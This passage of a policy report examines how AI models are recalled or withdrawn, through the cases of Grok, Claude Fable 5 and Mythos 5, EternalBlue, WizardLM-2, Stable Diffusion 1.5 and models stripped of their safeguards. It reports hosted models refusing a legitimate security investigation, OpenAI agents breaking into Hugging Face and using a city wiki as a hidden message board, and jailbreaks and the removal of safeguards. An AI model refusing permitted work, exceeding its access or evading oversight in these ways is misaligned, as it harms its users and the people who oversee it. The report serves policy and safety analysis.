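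The delay was much longer if counted from an earlier episode. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users were replying to women's photographs on X by asking Grok to remove the women's clothes, and that Grok was producing pictures of them in lingerie or bikinis. That was enough evidence to investigate, and X added the new editing feature seven months later.

Three outside groups counted the images.

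| Who counted | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher | 24 hours on 5–6 January | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |
| The New York Times | Nine days to 8 January | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group | 29 December to 8 January | About 3 million sexualised images, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children |

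The counts agree fairly well. Oh's hourly rate would give about 1.4 million images in nine days. The campaign group's total of 3 million is higher partly because it also covers men and children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had posted. It did not examine the users' instructions, so its total includes pictures of invented people, and nobody knows how many showed a real person who had not agreed. On the group's estimate, each day of delay added about 270,000 images.

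Grok's developer had full control of the model but only partly corrected the fault. After the second restriction, Reuters reporters gave the Grok chatbot 55 requests to sexualise photographs, in many cases telling it that the subject had not consented. Grok complied with 45. In a second round later in January, it complied with 29 of 43. Fewer sexualised images were appearing publicly on X, so the restriction did some good there.

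Correcting the model also did not remove pictures already in circulation. X could delete posts but not the copies users had saved, just as a developer cannot delete software that users have downloaded.

### How the government stopped Claude Fable 5

Claude's developer, Anthropic, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It had the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to approved partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of danger. When a classifier blocked a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* gives Anthropic's estimate that this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping all customers' data for 30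 days to look for attacks, even where it had promised to keep none.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable and within two days found a way around its safeguards (a jailbreak). Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they urged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that the hacking abilities of other companies' models worried him too. At least five more companies called officials about Fable, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

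The two sides disagree about what happened on 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that officials had called at 1 p.m., given the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. By about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model.

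The detection lag was therefore about two days, the decision lag one day and the remedy lag under five hours.

Lutnick had ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. O'Brien and colleagues would call this a limit on users, and they note that such limits depend on knowing who the users are. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, though Lutnick had not ordered a shutdown.

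### The government's reasons

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the government's case on X the next day, writing that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable, and that the administration had then acted reluctantly. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), his main argument was that a way around the guardrails on a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

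In the order itself, Lutnick gave another reason, the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) describes the letter.

This explains the order better than the jailbreak does. The jailbreak bypassed Fable's safeguards, but Lutnick also stopped Mythos, which had fewer safeguards to bypass. Officials were already worried about who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reports that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved, and that officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable came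 out. The government allowed Mythos back first. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that more than 100 American companies and agencies regained access to it in the last week of June, while Fable, the better-guarded version, remained unavailable until 1 July.

Politics may also have played a part. Earlier in the year the administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection.

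Officials also felt misled about the release. One told Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that Anthropic had released the model knowing a jailbreak was possible. Anthropic had said at the launch that no safeguard could be perfect, and it says the government, which had helped to test Fable, explicitly approved the release. If so, officials had accepted the general risk and changed their minds when they saw an example of it.

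### What the Amazon researchers had found

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the Amazon report. The researchers' prompts led Fable to identify several software flaws, and it wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. At least eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

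If that is right, attackers could get elsewhere anything they lost when Fable was withdrawn. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to it. She said the researchers had asked the kind of question that people defending their own systems ask every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. But administration officials told Fox Business that the bypass had given access to the full hacking abilities of the stronger model.

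Most of the evidence on this point comes through Anthropic, which ran the comparison and gave Moussouris the report. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

The comparison shows only that weaker models could find the flaws the Amazon researchers had used as examples, which Anthropic says were minor and already known. It doesn't show how Fable would have done with the same technique on harder targets, where its advantage over weaker models would matter. Anthropic replies that the bypass reached only probably harmless requests that it had blocked as a precaution, and that the core protections held. Testing that claim would mean using the technique to attempt serious attacks, and neither side has described doing so. Still, the officials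 had the burden of showing that the bypass went further, and their public statements gave no technical detail.

### Whether the suspension was justified

The suspension worked very well as a recall. Anthropic reached every user in one evening, and when the government was satisfied, it reversed the decision and nobody had to repair anything. On the published evidence, though, the danger probably did not justify the suspension, at least not for the full 19 days.

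Officials had a reasonable case for acting on the first evening. The warning came from a company with a strong financial reason to protect Anthropic, and officials could not know within a day how far the bypass went. Waiting for injuries, as the agencies did with the Janssen vaccine, makes less sense for a hacking tool, because one attack on a bank or a power grid could do enormous damage. Shutting down a hosted model is also easy to undo.

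That argument weakens with each further day. Anthropic said on 12 June that other public models could find the same flaws (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The Commerce Department's testers could presumably have checked this within days. Technical staff were meeting officials by 15 June, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks were at an impasse by the 16th. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the department, later told Congress that there had been no interagency review before the order and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

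Anthropic also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything, because every model has such jailbreaks. Axios reported an official's reply that the standard applied only to models as capable as Mythos. The reply is fair in principle, since the same bypass matters more on a more dangerous model, but it holds only if the bypass exposes the extra danger, which is in dispute.

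Anthropic had a milder way to correct the jailbreak. It already sent suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, and it could have sent every request about software flaws there while it worked on a better filter. Programmers would have lost some of Fable's help, but everybody else could have kept using it. This would not have addressed the concern about foreign intelligence services. Approved lists, like the one the government adopted for Mythos on 26 June, were a better fit for that.

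Nobody has published an estimate of the losses from the suspension. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers lost only the advantage Fable had over another good model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that companies that had built Fable into their own systems risked interruptions. The partners who used Mythos to find flaws in their own software had to stop for two weeks or more. Few customers can have come to depend on Fable in the three days it had been on sale, and the same order six months later would have been much more disruptive.

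The suspension also affected models that were not yet on sale. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the suspension amounted to a licensing regime, because no company would now risk a fight with the White House. On 26 June another developer, at the government's request, released its new model only to a small group of trusted partners, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models. The quick correction thus led to more control over models before their release, although officials and companies agreed to this informally and no statute sets the terms.

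Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to make the next decision less arbitrary. It would rate a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily someone could learn of it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would rate low on the first. It might rate higher on the third, because by Anthropic's description it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The companies drafting the scale sell the models whose jailbreaks it would rate, so a government would want its own testers to do the rating.

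### The new classifier and its false alarms

To get Fable back on the market, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. But Anthropic says the answers that get through are too vague to help an attacker, and its monitoring may catch someone who tries 100 times.

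Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would also stop more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but gave no figure. Safeguards of this kind mostly stop innocent people even when they work well, because attackers are rare. If 100 sessions in a million were malicious and the classifiers interrupted 5% of all sessions, the ceiling Anthropic gave at launch, they would interrupt 50,000 sessions, at least 49,900 of them innocent. The people stopped included defenders looking for flaws in their own code, so a filter that is too strict can leave software less secure.

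Anthropic loosened the safeguards two months later. When it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it said that its newest cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false alarms (Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*). Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports an 85% cut in interventions on medical and biological questions. It also quotes Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, who said the interruptions were one reason his customers wanted to rely less on Claude. Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for June or July, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 60% cut reversed all or only part of the increase caused by the new classifier.

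With the same release, Anthropic partly gave up its 30-day retention of customer data. Eligible business customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention until Anthropic finishes a system that stores the data on servers the customer controls. Anthropic will have no stored conversations from those customers to search for jailbreaks that its classifiers missed, so new jailbreaks will be harder to detect.

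## EternalBlue, WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 after they were copied

Anthropic could withdraw Claude Fable 5 from its servers in one evening, but a maker whose product strangers have already copied can delete only its own files. The US National Security Agency (NSA) lost control of the hacking tool EternalBlue in 2017, when a group that had obtained it published it online. Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM-2 too early in 2024 and tried to withdraw it. The New York company Runway deleted the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 the same year, almost two years after publishing it. Copies of all three are still in circulation.

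### EternalBlue and the Windows patch

The NSA used a tool called EternalBlue to break into Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft did not know about. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that the tool had been stolen. Microsoft then released a patch to fix the flaw. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue for anyone to download.

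| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the patch | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | The WannaCry attack begins | 59 |
| 27 June | The NotPetya attack begins | 105 |

The NSA could not get EternalBlue back from everyone who had downloaded it, so the only remedy was to protect the computers it could attack. That protection had been available for a month when EternalBlue became public.

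WannaCry was ransomware, which scrambles the files on a computer and demands payment to restore them. It used EternalBlue to spread between computers without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries within a few days. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, kept the number from going much higher. He found that the program checked for a certain web address before it ran, and when he registered that address on the first day, most copies stopped spreading. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

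Britain's National Health Service (NHS) was one of the largest victims. The National Audit Office, which audits the British government, found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England and infected nearly 600 general practices. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the true number was over 19,000. Five areas had to send emergency patients further away. The health department later estimated the cost at £92 million. A study of hospital records found no rise in deaths at the infected hospitals, but deaths are a crude measure of harm from delayed treatment.

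NotPetya did more damage, though it began only in Ukraine. Its makers hid it in an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used, and it spread through the networks of firms with offices there. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, and estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million. Merck, the maker of rofecoxib, claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers. A White House estimate put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military.

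### Why patched software did not mean patched computers

Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected had computers that lacked the patch or ran versions of Windows too old to receive it. Microsoft had stopped supporting Windows XP in 2014 and gave all its users a patch only after WannaCry had begun to spread. But most of the infected NHS computers ran Windows 7, for which a patch had been available since March. Windows 7 also ran on about 98% of the infected computers that the security company Kaspersky detected worldwide.

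Home computers usually install Windows updates automatically. Organisations often turn this off and test each update first, because an update can stop other programs from working. That caution is reasonable, since a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed its customers' Windows computers in 2024. Hospitals also own scanners and other equipment with Windows built in, which only the manufacturer can update. Some staff also failed to do the work. The NHS's technology body had sent critical alerts about the flaw in March and April, but the health department had no formal way of checking whether the trusts had acted on them, so nobody knew how many had until the attack.

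More than a billion Windows computers were in use, so a patch that reached 99% of them would still have left over 10 million vulnerable.

A missed computer was also more dangerous than a missed car. An unrepaired Takata inflator can injure the people in one vehicle, whereas a computer infected with WannaCry attacked others. NotPetya also collected passwords on each computer it entered and used them to log in to more, including some that had the patch. A company that had patched nearly all of its computers could therefore lose most of them through the few it had overlooked. The auditors concluded that trusts unable to install the patch could have kept WannaCry out with a properly managed firewall.

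NotPetya struck 46 days after WannaCry made headlines around the world, and enough computers were still unpatched for it to spread. In August 2018, seventeen months after the patch, a variant of WannaCry stopped production at factories of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which had connected a new machine to its network without checking it for viruses. Criminals kept using EternalBlue for years after that.

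The longest delay, however, came before the patch. The NSA knew of the flaw for more than five years while Microsoft did not. The agency neither made nor regulated Windows, so it had no legal duty to report the flaw. If it had told Microsoft in 2012, computers sold after that year would have had the fix from the start, and owners of older ones would have had five years to install it instead of two months. Former officials told The Washington Post that the tool had produced exceptional intelligence, which the agency would have lost by reporting the flaw. Nobody outside the government can weigh that intelligence against the damage. But keeping the flaw secret also carried the risk that someone would steal the tool, and the NSA should have counted that risk because it could not take the tool back afterwards.

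### WizardLM-2, withdrawn within hours

WizardLM-2 was a set of three language models from a Beijing-based team at Microsoft Research Asia. The team announced them on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and wrote that people who compared answers had rated the largest close to one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It published the weights of the smallest and the largest for anyone to download. Microsoft deleted them a few hours later, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

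The WizardLM-2 team had skipped a step that Microsoft requires before any release. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) quotes The Information, the technology news site that first described the withdrawal. Microsoft's policy requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve each model after testing whether it can carry out harmful tasks, such as writing violent or disturbing content. Android Authority reproduced the team's apology of 16 April 2024, which said the team had "accidentally missed" the toxicity test because it had not released a model for months and did not know the new procedure.

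Nobody has published the exact time between WizardLM-2's release and its removal. The team dated its release notes Monday 15 April, while The Information placed the release on Tuesday. Beijing is twelve hours ahead of New York in April, which may explain the difference. The apology came on Tuesday, so the weights cannot have been up for much more than a day. According to both news reports, they were up for a matter of hours. Detecting the problem and deciding to remove the weights therefore took far less time than the four days OpenAI needed for GPT-4o.

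Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 too slowly to prevent copying. A Hugging Face user called alpindale uploaded a copy of the largest model on 16 April, according to the upload history of *WizardLM-2-8x22B* on Hugging Face. Another user, gobean, wrote there that he had downloaded the files on release day. The smallest model also reappeared, on a page where it is described as a reupload of files "taken down by microsoft" (Hugging Face).

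Companies also kept offering the model, including OctoAI, which ran open models for paying customers and had set up WizardLM-2 just before the withdrawal. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* reports that the withdrawal increased demand, because users assumed the model was toxic and hurried to save copies.

Those copies are still available. Alpindale's was downloaded 9,808 times in one month in mid-2026 (Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*). A copy of the smallest model was still online in March 2026 (Hugging Face's *microsoft_WizardLM-2-7B*). Featherless, a company that runs open models for customers, listed the 8x22B model in May (*WizardLM 2 8x22B*, 2024). Ollama, whose program lets people run models on their own computers, offers both sizes. Its page shows a count of 615,400, apparently of downloads.

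Download counts measure use only roughly, because a program that fetches the files every time it starts can be counted many times, while a hosting company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of people. But the counts show that people still want a model that its makers withdrew over two years earlier and that newer models have long surpassed.

The team promised to run the missing test quickly and then release the models again (teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM 2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing*). It seems never to have done so. In June 2026 the team's Hugging Face page, *WizardLM*, listed no models, and Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media. OctoAI and a partner, Vijil, ran the only public test of WizardLM-2's toxicity, giving 9,900 prompts to it and two other models.

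| Model | Overall score given by OctoAI | Average of the category scores, weighted by number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 92.9 | 98.6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, the model Microsoft's team had started from | 89.5 | 90.4 |

Higher scores mean fewer toxic answers. OctoAI's overall figure for the second model does not match its own category results, but on either measure WizardLM-2 did much better than the model it came from. The French company Mistral had published that model a week earlier, and nobody withdrew it. OctoAI was selling access to WizardLM-2, so it had a reason to want a good result. The test covered insults, threats and sexual content but not help with weapons or crime. Still, the model Microsoft withdrew was probably less offensive than one anyone could already download, and there is no evidence that the copies have caused any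 particular harm.

When Microsoft deleted the original WizardLM-2 files, users lost the reference they could have used to check whether a copy was genuine. Gobean wrote that he trusted only his own set of files to match the release. Someone could upload an altered model under the same name, and few users would be able to tell.

Of the three models the team announced, only the middle-sized one stayed out of circulation. The team had not published its weights before the withdrawal, and Ollama's page still lists it as "coming soon". Microsoft applied its safety procedure late, so the procedure kept this model from being released but did not take the other two out of circulation.

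Three months after WizardLM-2's release, a report on open-weight models from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted that people can go on sharing a model by other means after a site such as Hugging Face has deleted it. Mistral had released an earlier model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that has no central server to shut down. NTIA also pointed out that large models usually run in commercial data centres, where takedown requests have more effect. The smallest WizardLM-2 model is a 4.1-gigabyte file on Ollama, which an ordinary laptop can run. The largest has 141 billion parameters, so most people would have to use it through a company such as Featherless. Microsoft could have asked those few companies to stop, but it had little legal ground to insist, since it had released the models under an irrevocable licence that lets anyone copy them.

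### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its training data

Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates pictures from written descriptions. Runway published its weights on Hugging Face in October 2022. Stability AI, the British company that had paid for much of the computing, asked Hugging Face to take the model down, saying it was a leak of its property, but dropped the request almost immediately. Within months the model was one of the most widely used image models, and volunteers had made thousands of variations on it.

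The developers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on part of LAION-5B, a list of links to about 5.85 billion captioned pictures that the German non-profit LAION had gathered automatically from the web. On 20 December 2023 David Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported that the list included links to 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse, or about one in 1.8 million. Child protection organisations and matching software confirmed 1,008 of them. Thiel considered his count too low because many links no longer worked. Nobody knows how many of these images were in the model's training data, because the developers used only part of the list.

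Thiel thought these abuse images probably had some influence on what the model could do, but he did not claim that they explained it. A model that has learned what children look like and what sexual images look like can combine the two even if its training data included no images of abuse. The makers' use of the images was also wrong in itself, because they were records of crimes against real children. Thiel recommended that developers retire models based on version 1.5 that had no added safeguards, and that sites stop distributing them where feasible.

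In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child abuse, reported that users of one hidden forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. The charity's analysts examined about 11,000 and judged that nearly 3,000 broke British law. The charity also found that offenders preferred openly available models, above all Stable Diffusion, which they could run on their own computers where no company would see what they made.

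LAION took its list offline when Thiel's report came out, and published a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed on 30 August 2024. The new list will help developers who train models on it, but it did not change models already trained on the old one.

Runway left its model up for eight months after Thiel's report. It deleted the page on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION released the cleaned list, and at first gave no reason. The next day it told the Associated Press that the deletion was a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained". Runway did not say whether the Stanford findings had influenced it. Its explanation may be true, as it had moved on to making videos, but a company that wanted to distance itself from the images without admitting anything might have given the same one.

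If the signal dates from Thiel's report, the detection lag was 14 months and the decision lag 8. But there is a case for dating it to October 2021, when Abeba Birhane and two colleagues reported that an earlier LAION collection, of 400 million pictures, contained pornography and images of rape. That was reason enough to search the larger collection for images of child abuse before training anything on it. On this reading, the warning came a year before the release, and all 22 months the model spent on Hugging Face count as decision lag. Evidence of the fault in General Motors' ignition switch also existed before the first customer had the car.

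The deletion mostly inconvenienced ordinary users. Many programs downloaded the model from Runway's page during installation, and these stopped working until their developers pointed them to another source. Volunteers soon put an identical copy on Hugging Face, stating that it mirrored Runway's deleted page and that they had no connection with the company. In 2025 it was still among the most downloaded image generators on the site. People who had saved the model, including the offenders the Internet Watch Foundation had described, could still use it.

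In November 2022 Stability AI released a safer version, Stable Diffusion 2.0, after filtering sexual images out of its training data, but many users disliked it and stayed with 1.5. Some ChatGPT users later campaigned to keep GPT-4o, but OpenAI could eventually retire it anyway. Stability AI could not withdraw the copies of 1.5 that people had already downloaded.

The licence for Stable Diffusion prohibited any use that exploited or harmed minors. It also called for reasonable efforts by users to run the latest version and reserved the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but the model had no mechanism for restricting its use remotely.

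### Models without safeguards in 2026

Stable Diffusion 1.5 came with few protections. Most open-weight language models are now trained to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove these safeguards. People who share the modified models usually label them "uncensored" or "abliterated". Researchers have counted these models on Hugging Face in several ways.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) started from a small set of models whose status was known and used the links between models and the data behind them to find more than 11,000 without safeguards, some of which ran behind criminal services. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 repositories, the pages where people post models. In May 2026, WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported over 6,000 models labelled "abliterated", up from about 600 in 2024. According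 to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, counted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised a model as uncensored or without safeguards in late September 2026, the highest of these figures.

| Count | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 11,000 | August 2025 | Models judged to lack safeguards, from their links to other models and data |
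| 8,608 | September 2025 | Repositories in a study of models with altered safeguards |
| Over 6,000 | May 2026 | Models labelled "abliterated" |
| Over 29,000 | September 2026 | Repositories advertised as uncensored or without safeguards |

The rows do not form a trend, because each count used a different definition. Only the rise from 600 to 6,000 compares counts with the same label over time. The 29,000 repositories contain far fewer than 29,000 different models, because volunteers often repost the same model in several compressed forms to fit different computers. Models advertised as having no safeguards may also still have them. Hugging Face passed two million models in 2025, so the repositories are probably less than 2% of what the site holds. But duplicates make a recall harder, since removing a model means finding every copy.

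Tech Against Terrorism found altered copies of popular open-weight models online less than three days after release, and within a day for one model from the Chinese company Alibaba. To withdraw a model before anyone had removed its safeguards, a developer would have to discover the danger in that time. Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 that fast, but it did so because it had missed a procedure, which it could identify without waiting for evidence of harm.

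### What the stripped models answer

Tech Against Terrorism tests models with questions that a person planning an attack might ask. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reported the first results in July 2026. Two of the 27 models tested had been stripped of their safeguards, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The second round, in October, used 627 questions. All 13 stripped models failed, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). CBS News reported that one of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, scored 97 out of 100 with its safeguards and about 3 without them.

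Ordinary models did not do well either. Of the 134 that the group ranked, 81 gave at least one complete answer and another 51 gave some useful advice. The other two, both from Anthropic, gave neither. The standard is strict, because a model fails if it gives even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Unaltered open-weight models scored about the same as models that stay on their developers' servers.

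If a hosted model fails a test, its developer can correct it for every user, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version, and people who want the old one don't have to download it.

How much harm the stripped models have done is much less certain. The benchmark measures whether a model supplies what someone asked for, but that person may still be unable to act on the answer. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models. It separately lists more than 30 cases, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which some AI tool helped with terrorism, extremism or mass violence, but that list also covers hosted chatbots. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from a British defence think tank, notes that most documented criminal use of AI so far has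 involved hosted models.

That may reflect what gets documented more than what criminals do. Anthropic and OpenAI can search their own customers' conversations for misuse and publish what they find. Nobody can do this for a model running on someone's laptop, and its developer receives no reports and has no logs. Copying lengthens the detection lag as well as removing the remedy. When people run a model in private, nobody can measure the number of units in use or the excess risk of each, which are both terms in the harm formula. Known cases could be lacking because stripped models are harmless or because offenders use them out of sight.

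### Selling access

Some people have turned stripped models into products. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that a self-described National Socialist gave one a persona and sold it as a chatbot for $14.88, a number neo-Nazis use as a symbol. When Tech Against Terrorism tested the chatbot, it answered questions about explosives and biological toxins.

Abliteration.ai sells the same kind of access openly. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a service, available through a web browser or to other programs, that includes a stripped version of GLM-5.3, one of the strongest open-weight models. The company's co-founder argues that defenders of computer systems need to imitate attackers and that ordinary models refuse to help them. Some security firms agree, while others prefer to adapt an ordinary model themselves. The company offers customers a configurable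 filter and says it is working on preventing violence, but it had no robust identity checks at launch.

Because these services are hosted, their owners and server providers can still restrict them or shut them down. A customer who loses access can download a similar model for free, but many people lack the equipment to run a large one.

On 25 June 2026 the European research group AI Forensics asked the most prominent image-editing apps that users had built on Hugging Face to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that the models behind seven of the top nine did so at the first attempt, with no trick in the wording. Five months earlier, X had restricted Grok for doing the same thing. Hugging Face hosts the apps and could remove them, and in August AI Forensics showed that a program could find such apps automatically.

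Hugging Face says it moderates its site continuously and regularly acts on models and apps that break its rules. It opposes Tech Against Terrorism's proposals to limit the distribution of models stripped of their safeguards. Yacine Jernite, its head of machine learning and society, called the proposals incompatible with open research. He told CBS News that a model without safeguards is not necessarily harmful, because refusals also block legitimate work. When agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff asked advanced hosted models to help investigate. The models refused because they mistook the investigation for an attack, so the staff used Chinese open-weight models instead.

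The example is a good argument for open-weight models but a weaker one for copies stripped of their safeguards, since Jernite did not say that the models his colleagues used had lost theirs. It still shows how a ban on altered copies could hinder investigations, because the next investigator may find that an unaltered model refuses too.

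## What recall powers can do once model weights are copied

Microsoft and Runway deleted their models by choice, but copies of both stayed in use. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to require such a deletion. It can act against developers anywhere in the world but can do little about people who already have a copy.

### Recall and withdrawal in the EU's AI Act

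The EU's 2024 AI Act defines recall and withdrawal separately (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 3*). A recall is any measure aimed at getting an AI system back from those using it, taking it out of service or disabling it. A withdrawal is any measure aimed at keeping a system still in the supply chain off the market. Both terms therefore mean much the same for AI as they do for cars and medicines.

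Both definitions depend on what a measure is meant to do, not on whether it works. A company that asked every known user to delete a model might therefore have carried out a recall even if nobody complied.

Both also apply to AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot, whereas the Commission's new power applies to the models inside them. *Article 93* lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". A general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task and work inside many products.

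The Act does not define recall for models, so the Commission would presumably borrow its definition for AI systems. That definition covers only systems supplied to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. On that reading, a recall would not have to cover a model on a hobbyist's laptop.

Article 93 only lets the Commission "request" these measures, but a company that ignores a request risks a fine. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may hold talks with the company. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.

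The rules apply to any company that supplies a model in the EU, wherever it is based and whether or not it charges, according to a European Commission Q&A page. They therefore cover the Chinese companies that give their weights away, though the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or income in Europe.

So far the European Commission has mostly asked developers for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the first formal requests, which went out on 29 August 2026. In some of them the Commission asked how developers monitor their models after release, and if the answers are inadequate it can test a model itself. On 11 September, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", though Cornelißen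 thinks a recall is unlikely.

The Act also tries to shorten the detection lag. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Act doesn't set a number of days. OpenAI reported that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Cornelißen cites a news report that OpenAI's leadership had known about this for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly on 5 September. The Commission would not say when it had received OpenAI's report. American carmakers have five working days to report a safety defect after deciding that one exists, but GM took years to make that decision.

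### What an order could reach

If the Commission recalled an open-weight model, the developer would first delete the files from its own page, which took Microsoft a matter of hours with WizardLM-2. The developer would then depend on other companies to remove their copies, because the Commission's request binds only the provider.

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face hold copies that volunteers have uploaded. The AI Act's definition of "distributor" covers those who supply AI systems but not those who supply models. The EU's Digital Services Act can make a hosting site liable if it keeps illegal content after learning of it, and a recalled model might count as illegal content. But the AI Act treats a model as supplied on the market only if this is done as a commercial activity, so a volunteer who shares a copy for free may have broken no rule.

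Companies that run the model for paying customers are easier to reach because they have names, addresses and contracts. They also supply a finished system, which national regulators can recall under other parts of the Act.

Nobody has a list of the people with private copies of model weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI models from 2025. OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o in a day, but it could not have taken back gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. If each download were a separate copy, which overstates the number, a recall as complete as Honda's, at 95%, would still leave 150,000 copies from a single month. Unlike the owner of an unrepaired Honda, anyone with one of those copies could make more.

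### Deletion orders and shutdown duties in the United States

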